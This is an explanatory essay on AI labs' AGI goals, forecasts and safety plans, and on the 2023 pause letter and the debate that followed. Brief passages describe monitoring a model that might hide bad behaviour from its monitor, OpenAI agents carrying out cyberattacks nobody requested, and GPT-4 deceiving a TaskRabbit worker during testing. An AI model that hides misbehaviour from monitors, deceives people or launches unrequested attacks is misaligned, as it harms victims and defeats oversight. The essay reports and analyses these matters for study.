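Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind hopes to build AGI without causing harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. Their plan, which rests on four assumptions, covers a Level 4 system and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to later work.

- Nothing they know of stops AI at the human level. People alone will therefore not be able to supervise it, and AI systems will have to help.
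- Powerful AI is plausible by 2030. They therefore favour methods that they can add quickly to current training over methods with better theoretical guarantees that may come too late.
- AI that automates research could set off a runaway feedback loop, leaving little time to react. AI may then have to do more of the safety work too.
- Capabilities will not jump suddenly without a matching jump in computing power or research effort. Researchers can therefore test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next.

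The last two assumptions are compatible in theory, because Shah and colleagues measure continuity against effort rather than time. But if automated research produced several generations of models within months, people would have only weeks to learn from each one. The plan to test and correct would therefore be weakest in the situation that most worries Shah and colleagues.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who or what is at fault. Misuse is the fault of a user with bad intentions, and misalignment is the fault of an AI that knowingly does harm its developer did not intend. The other categories are honest mistakes by an AI and structural risks, which arise between many people, companies and systems without any one of them being to blame. The plan deals only with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and think structural risks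 often need new norms or institutions that no developer can create alone. A race between labs is a structural risk, so the plan leaves out much of the problem that the payoff table described, although Shah and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom on safety" and ask for common standards.

To prevent misuse, researchers work out how an attacker might do great damage with a model, then test whether the model has the necessary skills. If it does, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts access and protects its weights from theft. A red team then tries to get past these defences, with extra help such as full knowledge of how they work, because real attackers may put in more effort. Deleting the dangerous skill would be better, but Shah and colleagues report that researchers have not found a good way to do so.

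There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is better training, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. The second is to assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who may be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. Shah and colleagues are wary of training the model on the monitor's verdicts, since it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

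A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to a terrorist, so reducing misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly have this effect. They think the trade-off is avoidable in principle, and recommend robustness, control measures and good governance. Google DeepMind's plan includes versions of the first two, so the paper's argument mostly affects the plan's priorities, because access controls and monitoring become more important as alignment improves.

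### What Hassabis and Legg expect

Demis Hassabis, another founder, stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and called AGI "close at hand" (ANI, *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role*, 2026). In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years, or 2028 to 2029.

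Demis Hassabis's forecasts have shortened quickly. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in June he still expected AGI in three to five years, but four months later he expected it in two to three. The latest date in his forecast therefore moved about 20 months earlier. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that accounts of his earlier forecasts differ.

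Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including original thought. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which in Kanchwala's account means training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version with a 1901 cutoff and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target.

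Legg sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically can. His "full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder reported that he estimated a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later.

The two founders, Hassabis and Legg, disagree more than their dates suggest. Hassabis's definition of AGI resembles Legg's definition of full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, the gap Legg expects between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033, after Hassabis's date.

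Hassabis has said that winning means bringing AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit, as InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reported. But he told the Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Around the same time, at a summit in Dublin, he warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised safety standards. These statements are consistent only if someone can raise standards soon without getting the rules wrong, and he expects AGI in about the time a major law usually takes.

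### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Amodei sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his full definition describes something like a remote workforce. The system can use a keyboard, a mouse, video and the internet, and can give people instructions or order materials. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment through a computer, and it works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

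In January 2026 he thought such a system could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. Kanchwala reports that a year earlier, at Davos, he predicted AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. The definitions differ a little, but both forecasts point to between January 2027 and January 2028. His forecast has hardly changed, unlike Hassabis's. He bases it mainly on the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks.

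Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives two reasons why people who think AI could be catastrophic would build it. First, some dangers appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. Second, if powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have careful developers at the front than leave that position to others. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading lab adopts a safety practice and its competitors copy it because customers, employees and governments come to expect it.

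There is some evidence that AI developers copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its scaling policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. But governments were asking for such documents at the time, so the others might have written them anyway. Publishing a framework also requires little sacrifice, and nobody has yet shown that competitors would copy a practice that made a lab lose its lead.

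The obvious objection is that another strong lab speeds up the race by attracting investment, giving rivals someone to beat and showing them what is possible. By its own account, Anthropic had a version of Claude, its AI model, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up progress. OpenAI started the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Supporters can conclude that holding back achieved little, while critics can conclude that Anthropic's restraint lasted only until a competitor released a product. By 2026 Anthropic's models were among the strongest in the world, so it was helping to set the pace of AI development.

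If a careful lab's entry into the race shortened the time before powerful AI from ten years to nine, the industry's yearly safety effort would have to rise by about 11 percent to keep the total the same. The industry could easily manage this if rivals copied the newcomer, but would struggle otherwise. Safety work on stronger models may also be worth more than earlier work, which would favour Anthropic's argument. The disagreement is therefore about how much competitors imitate Anthropic and how much slower they would have moved without it.

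### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company wanted to build general intelligence and release it openly, if it could do so responsibly. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he said he wanted to give everyone a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals, probably through devices such as smart glasses. He contrasted this with companies that would use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. He gave no date, but thought the rest of the decade would probably determine which path the technology takes. He wrote briefly about safety, saying Meta must be rigorous about new risks and careful about what it makes open.

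Giving everyone their own superintelligence would address the concentration of power. It would do little about misalignment, and it could make misuse harder to prevent, because the defences in Google DeepMind's plan depend on restricting access to dangerous capabilities.

Microsoft came late to the goal because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until October 2025. The next month Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wants very advanced systems that serve people, stay within limits and mostly solve particular problems, for example in medicine, without much autonomy. Soon afterwards he said Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its control. This is one of the clearer promises by a large company, though he did not say what evidence would trigger it. Suleyman, who also co-founded DeepMind,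 had earlier proposed a test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues objected that a system with profit as its only target might be a safety risk.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the aim of understanding the universe. At the launch he argued that a very curious AI would be safe for people because it would find humanity interesting. This is a hope about the system's motives, which nobody yet knows how to check. xAI published a risk management framework in 2025. Musk's forecasts are bolder than most. He predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. In January 2026 he moved the date to 2026 or 2027.

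Safe Superintelligence has the strictest wording. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it with two partners in June 2024 to build one product, a safe superintelligence. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead. This is slightly stricter than Wiener's "pari passu", which requires only that the two keep pace. The founders did not explain how they would measure capabilities or safety. They also planned to release nothing before the final product, which would shield the company from commercial pressure but give the public little chance to learn from weaker versions. In November 2025 Sutskever said that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually. He estimated that systems that learn like humans, and could go on to surpass them, were 5 to 20 years away.

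### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu

Several Chinese developers state the goal as openly as American ones. DeepSeek describes its mission as unravelling the mystery of AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within his lifetime. He spoke mostly about original research and open source, and did not make the goal conditional on safety.

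At a conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty but only a starting point, and said the final goal is superintelligence. In Alibaba's roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf and finally improves itself beyond human ability. Wu backed this with a plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing infrastructure over three years. In the speech, he gave no condition for entering the self-improvement stage, which most worries safety researchers.

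Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spinoff now also called Z.ai, has long described its aim as making machines think like people. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. But Zhipu accepted the same condition as its American rivals, which bears on the assumption that China would never slow down.

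| Developer | Term | Definition | Date forecast | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | AGI | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (Legg) | Minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | 50 percent by 2028 | Same |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone | Possibly 2027, possibly much later | Safeguards tied to capabilities |
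| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Serves each user's own goals | None | Rigour about new risks, care about open release |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Very advanced, limited in autonomy, serves people | None | Stop if it might escape control |
| xAI | No fixed term | Smarter than any human (Musk) | 2025, later moved to 2026 or 2027 | Company risk framework |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | None published | 5 to 20 years from 2025 | Safety always stays ahead |
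| DeepSeek | AGI | None published | 2, 5 or 10 years from 2024 | None stated with the goal |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | General human cognition, then self-improvement beyond it | None | None stated with the goal |
| Zhipu | AGI | Machines that think like people | None | Seoul commitments |

### Is AGI a bad goal for research?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as a guiding goal, partly because the term is vague. People who use the same word assume that they agree, which the paper calls an "illusion of consensus". The differences between the developers above support this point. The paper also argues that a vague goal makes for bad science, because no result can count against an undefined claim. And a company that promises a system for every purpose can put off deciding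 what the system is for, which makes it hard for engineers to test the system under normal conditions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' other reasons concern money and power. Definitions of AGI can look purely technical but contain judgements about which abilities matter. OpenAI's definition, for example, uses economic value as the measure, which they see as incentives determining the goal. Few people outside the largest companies can afford to take part, and the experts whose work AGI is supposed to do seldom help set the goal. The researchers recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one, spreading computing power more evenly among them, and giving a larger role to other disciplines and to the people AI affects.

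Defenders of the goal answer that a bad definition should be replaced with a better one. Morris and colleagues wrote their levels partly for this purpose, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work avoids some of the traps. Burnell and colleagues accept much of the complaint, writing that ambiguity about AGI "fuels subjective claims", but conclude that the field needs measurements. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a machine is an AGI for all practical purposes if people make a real effort and still can't find a cognitive task at which it falls below human performance. A company cannot easily game this test, because its critics choose the tasks.

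Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that no definition can remove the cultural associations of "intelligence" and "generality", which let people project utopia or disaster onto AGI and ask for more power and resources. They also think AGI's main attraction, a single vision for the whole field, conflicts with having many goals. This argument is stronger about publicity than about science, since a researcher can use Legg's test without believing the publicity. Their own fallback goal, supporting and benefiting human beings, has the same weakness as AGI, since Meta and Microsoft already describe superintelligence in almost those words.

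Vague definitions of AGI hurt forecasts most. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three groups of forecasters. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so there is no clear way to score the prediction. The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, AI that can take over the coding at an AI lab. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) forecast AGI, which it defined as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. The panel's median date was 2050. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 may come from how AGI is defined.

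Some of it may also come from caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. In AI Forecast Ledger, only one of five settled predictions was a hit, but the ledger collects the loudest claims and counts late ones as misses. The forecasts of Hassabis, Legg and Amodei should therefore be taken seriously, with some allowance for delay.

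The most useful part of the criticism for safety is its demand for specific goals. Safe Superintelligence's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities cannot be tested until someone decides how to compare the two. The Seoul commitments are less ambitious, but once a company has published its threshold, outsiders can at least ask whether a model has crossed it.

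## The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. No lab agreed, but the letter brought the idea of a pause to a mass audience, and many of today's arguments about slowing AI down appeared within weeks.

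The race that worried the institute had begun only a few months earlier, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, chief executive Satya Nadella announced that "a race starts today". Google declared a "Code Red" and created a faster review process for its AI releases. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) attributes the pace of model releases to this competition. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* interpreted the letter as aimed mainly at Microsoft and OpenAI, although the institute had addressed it to all labs.

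### What the letter asked for

The main demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is that labs immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange this quickly. Other AI research could continue, and people could keep using existing models.

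During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee how labs followed them. A system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard taken from criminal law. The institute's footnote cites as precedent an OECD principle that AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk", but that is much easier to satisfy. Cars meet it even though they kill people every day. In 2023 nobody had a method that could show a language model met the letter's higher standard.

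The institute also wanted developers to work with policymakers on a list of governance measures:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
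- well-funded institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes that all this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The institute hoped that the companies would use the pause to coordinate, and that the demand for one would build political will for the rest. But the letter gives no criteria for ending the pause, so it is unclear what labs should have done after six months if the protocols were still unfinished.

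### The argument for a pause

The letter's case has six steps, the last of them unstated.

1. AI systems that compete with human intelligence could pose profound risks, as the leading labs themselves acknowledge.
2. People should plan for a change of this size with matching care and resources.
3. They are not doing so, because labs are racing to build systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control".
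4. Current systems are already becoming competitive with people at general tasks.
5. Developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The greater the possible effects, the better justified this confidence must be.
6. Nobody has such confidence about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anyone who accepts that step need only believe that nobody has shown the risks to be manageable, even if they doubt that a catastrophe is likely. People who think that critics must first demonstrate harm will reject the argument here, however worrying the other steps are.

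The evidence for the fourth step came from two companies that were selling GPT-4. The institute cited OpenAI's technical report on the model and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The companies' claims about GPT-4's abilities could still be correct, but the institute's reliance on them helps explain why some critics accused it of advertising for the labs.

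The six steps would justify stopping until developers had good evidence of safety, but they give no reason to choose six months. That length looks more like a guess about what the labs might accept.

The institute also quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a month earlier, which said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power. "We agree. That point is now," the institute replied. OpenAI could hardly object to its own principle and could only dispute the date, but neither of its measures is a pause. Training can start as soon as independent reviewers approve it, and a limit on growth still lets models get bigger, only more slowly.

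The institute argued that a pause was possible because society had already stopped or restricted human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. Its FAQ adds a better parallel, recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists halted experiments with it in the 1970s and agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference on rules for resuming them. Biotechnology went on to make great progress. The parallel is weaker on competition, because an academic laboratory that waited a year did not risk losing a market worth billions.

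### Who signed

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else saw the text only when asked to sign. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, both signed. Other signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. When The Decoder first reported on the letter, it had 1,125 signatories, including three researchers from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI.

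Some early signatures were false. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and pranksters added names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions two of the false names, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the pause. The institute then began verifying new signatures and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and the total later passed 30,000. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000, which may include names the institute had not yet checked.

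Musk's signature attracted particular suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and PC Gamer reports that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that the campaign was "not about one company". But the threshold would have restricted OpenAI most, because labs with weaker models could have kept training until they reached GPT-4's level, while OpenAI, already there, could not have advanced. Musk founded xAI later that year. His conduct is a reason to discount his signature, but it doesn't affect whether the letter's argument is sound.

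### Why they signed

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories about their motives. They wrote to the first hundred who had public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the pause would happen. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor, saw the letter as giving companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others were thinking of regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics,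 said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

Most did not share the fear of an apocalypse either. They worried about misinformation, fraud, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, badly paid data workers and the power of a few companies. Several traced these problems to developers releasing systems they did not understand, which was also the source of the larger fear. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who thought that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

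The study was a paper for a university course. Its response rate was 26 percent, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not. The institute had also personally approached many of the early signatories, who may have differed from the thousands who signed later. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat the signature count as a measure of support for the letter's demand. Many well-informed people thought the race was reckless, but far fewer thought that a six-month pause was the right response or that extinction was a serious prospect.

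### Did the letter distract from present harms?

The first work in the letter's footnotes is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned about the dangers of ever-larger language models. But Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, criticized the letter for "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

They argued that attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" distracted from the harm AI companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They also argued that writing as if a machine had a mind of its own makes people trust it too much and obscures the fact that a company chose to build and sell it. They wanted laws that would force companies to label synthetic media and disclose their training data and model designs, and that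 would hold them accountable for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected by AI, such as migrants at automated borders, content moderators and artists, to have a say.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the institute had also cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another cited researcher, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

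The institute replied in its FAQ that people could be concerned about both present and future harms, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. The two sides' proposals overlap: the letter proposes liability, auditing and watermarking, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that they agreed with several of its recommendations. The motives Struckman and Kupiec recorded also fit the institute's reply, since many people signed the letter, which warned of losing control of civilization, because they were worried about scams and low pay.

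The remaining dispute is about attention. Legislators have limited time, and a debate about extinction could crowd out a bill on data workers, or it could make them take AI seriously enough to pass one. Neither side offered evidence about which happens. The description of powerful systems as imaginary has become hard to defend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) recounts how a group of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026 that nobody had asked for. The point about responsibility is easier to defend, since OpenAI built those agents and is answerable for them.

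### Yudkowsky: far too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign the letter because it was "asking for too little", though he respected those who had signed and considered a six-month pause better than nothing (Yudkowsky, 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*). It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, in which case six months would be about one sixtieth of the time required. He also argued that researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but would not survive a failure with a system smarter than themselves.

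He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use in training. They would lower the cap over time, because better algorithms let a lab do more with the same chips. As a last resort, he argued, they should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre in another country by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

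Bengio accepted part of this criticism in advance. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) describes the institute's press conference, where he said that six months would not be enough "but we have to start somewhere", and that more ambitious proposals would have to follow. Even a short first pause might also have helped governments and labs learn how to verify a longer one.

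Yudkowsky's plan follows fairly directly from his premises. If building superintelligence soon means almost certain extinction, even a dangerous way of preventing it is worth considering. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent has to weigh that risk against the added risk of nuclear war, and will probably want a treaty without the air strikes. His timetable is also hard to check. It assumes that safety research will take decades even with the help of AI systems, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind now expect such systems to do much of that research.

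### Ng and LeCun: misguided and unworkable

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed the letter with LeCun online in early April 2023. Both thought AI had problems, such as bias and the concentration of power, but they opposed the pause.

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng thought human-level AI was decades away, so they argued that designing safety measures for a superhuman system was like designing seat belts before anyone had invented the car. LeCun noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no company had managed to build a fully self-driving car. In their view, fluent language made chatbots look more intelligent than they were. Ng reasoned that a six-month pause at the start of a fifty-year journey to AGI would hardly matter. He rejected the comparison with Asilomar because a new virus could have escaped from a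 laboratory in 1975, whereas he saw no realistic chance of an AI escaping human control for decades or longer.

Six months is 1 percent of fifty years, but about 8 percent of the time between the institute's letter and 2029, the later of the two dates that Demis Hassabis now gives for AGI. Ng's long timeline looks much less likely today. On the Google DeepMind scale, the leading models of 2026 probably already count as "Competent AGI". The seat-belt analogy is weaker for the same reason.

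Ng and LeCun also worried that a pause would do harm by delaying better models that would help in education and health care. LeCun compared the proposal to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the region's later decline in science. The comparison is a fair warning about an open-ended ban, but the Ottoman restrictions lasted far longer than six months. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products, as they do with drugs and aircraft, and to leave research alone. That would allow companies to test a dangerous model in private but not to sell it. This would be enough if all the danger came from customers' use of AI, but it would not cover what a model does inside the lab while its developers train it, test it or use it for research.

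Ng's most durable objection was that labs would not slow down while they and their countries were competing. He thought a moratorium imposed by governments would be even worse, because officials would be restricting a technology they did not understand. The institute replied that only a few companies could train such models, and that they would probably like to pause but felt they couldn't alone. If all of them committed publicly, the pressure on each would ease. The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

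In the original two-lab game, though, the labs keep such promises only if they can check on each other. The institute asked for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it, and in 2023 no inspectors worked inside the labs. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who had signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another.

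### Altman and the wrong technical target

At an MIT event on 13 April, Sam Altman agreed with parts of the letter, according to Business Insider, and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 and making it safer between the end of its training and its release. But he thought the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", a remark that SiliconANGLE (2023) also reported. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman said it was not and would not be "for some time".

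He said in his answer that OpenAI was instead building other things on top of GPT-4. CoinGape's *OpenAI CEO CEO Discusses Future GPT Plans* (2023) quotes him as saying that these raised "all sorts of safety issues" which the letter had left out. A developer can make an existing model more capable by training it further on particular tasks, connecting it to software tools or letting it work for longer on a problem. None of this necessarily requires a larger initial training run.

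Margaret Mitchell, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, made a related complaint, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that most researchers considered the total computation used in training a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

That proxy was reasonable in early 2023 but became less reliable. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a lab could match GPT-4 with a ninth of the original computation, and a lab that used the full allowance would get a much stronger model without breaking the rule. A fixed threshold therefore becomes looser every year, which is why Yudkowsky proposed a cap that falls over time. Much of the later progress also came from reinforcement learning and models that reason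 at length before they answer, as Altman implied.

His remark about the six months of testing is a less convincing reply, because OpenAI itself had chosen the tests and decided when GPT-4 was ready. The institute wanted outside experts to do both, and wanted labs to consider safety before training a stronger model as well as before releasing it.

### The risk of a sudden jump afterwards

A pause in training doesn't stop anyone from making chips or improving algorithms. If labs kept accumulating both, their first training run after the pause could be far larger than the last one before it. They would skip the intermediate models and lose the chance to find problems while systems were still fairly weak. Researchers call the unused capacity a compute overhang. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which the institute quoted, OpenAI had already given this problem as a reason to prefer that AGI arrive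 sooner.

This matters more the longer the pause lasts. If the computing power available for the largest runs grows fourfold each year, it would double in six months and grow about a thousandfold in five years. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a doubling makes progress about 41 percent faster, while a thousandfold increase makes it about 32 times as fast. The objection is therefore modest against the institute's six-month proposal but very serious against a long pause that leaves the chips in private hands.

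Labs that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, so the true overhang would probably be smaller. Governments could also end a pause gradually, by limiting how fast training runs grow. The letter doesn't propose this, but it does call for tracking large pools of computing power, which would at least have shown regulators how much capacity was unused.

### Amodei: too early to be useful

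Dario Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down, but in his September 2026 essay he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so trying to learn about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

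Part of this argument is hard to dispute, because a pause gives researchers more time only with the models that exist when it begins. Stopping in 2023 would have given them six more months with GPT-4 but no extra time with the agents of 2026. If alignment research depends on experiments with systems that can deceive and scheme, it is better to wait to pause until such systems exist.

GPT-4 did provide some useful evidence, however. The Future of Life Institute pointed out at the time that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, testers had prompted the model to deceive a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. This was an early example of the deception that researchers now study, although the testers had steered the model and it was not deceiving him for its own purposes.

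A larger problem with Amodei's objection is that the letter did answer his question. It proposed using the time for shared protocols, outside audits, regulators and liability rules, most of which depend less than technical research does on how capable the newest model is. Setting up and staffing an agency takes about as long whether models are weak or strong. A pause in 2023 would have given governments six more months before the first dangerous agents appeared, though it is doubtful that they would have used them, because legislators rarely act on a danger they cannot yet see. Amodei's objection is therefore strong against a pause for technical research but weaker against one for governance.

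### What the labs did

Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had little to say about the letter in the days after it came out. Mollman (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed it on a podcast that week but would not commit to a pause. No major lab announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for several weeks that spring, but over concerns about personal data and the protection of children.

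OpenAI came closest to doing what the institute wanted, though because of an ordinary gap between products, not the letter. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), which the outlet updated in June, indicates that the company had still not begun training GPT-4's successor, though no outsider could verify this. Meanwhile, Google was developing Gemini to compete with GPT-4.

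GPT-4 was the first model known to have used more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level, from several companies and countries, and developers have trained many more since. The first of the letter's two main demands on labs, a halt to training larger models, therefore failed completely. The second, for shared and independently audited protocols, has partly succeeded. Labs now publish safety frameworks and some allow outside evaluations, but none of these arrangements comes close to the letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

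The letter had more effect on the public debate. UNESCO cited it when urging its member states to adopt ethical rules for AI more quickly. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed it, became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce within months. Several of the governance measures on the institute's list have since become law in at least one jurisdiction. The letter's influence on these events is hard to determine because ChatGPT's success was putting AI on governments' agendas at the same time. The letter did attract attention, which most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had wanted more than a pause.

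### From a pause to a prohibition

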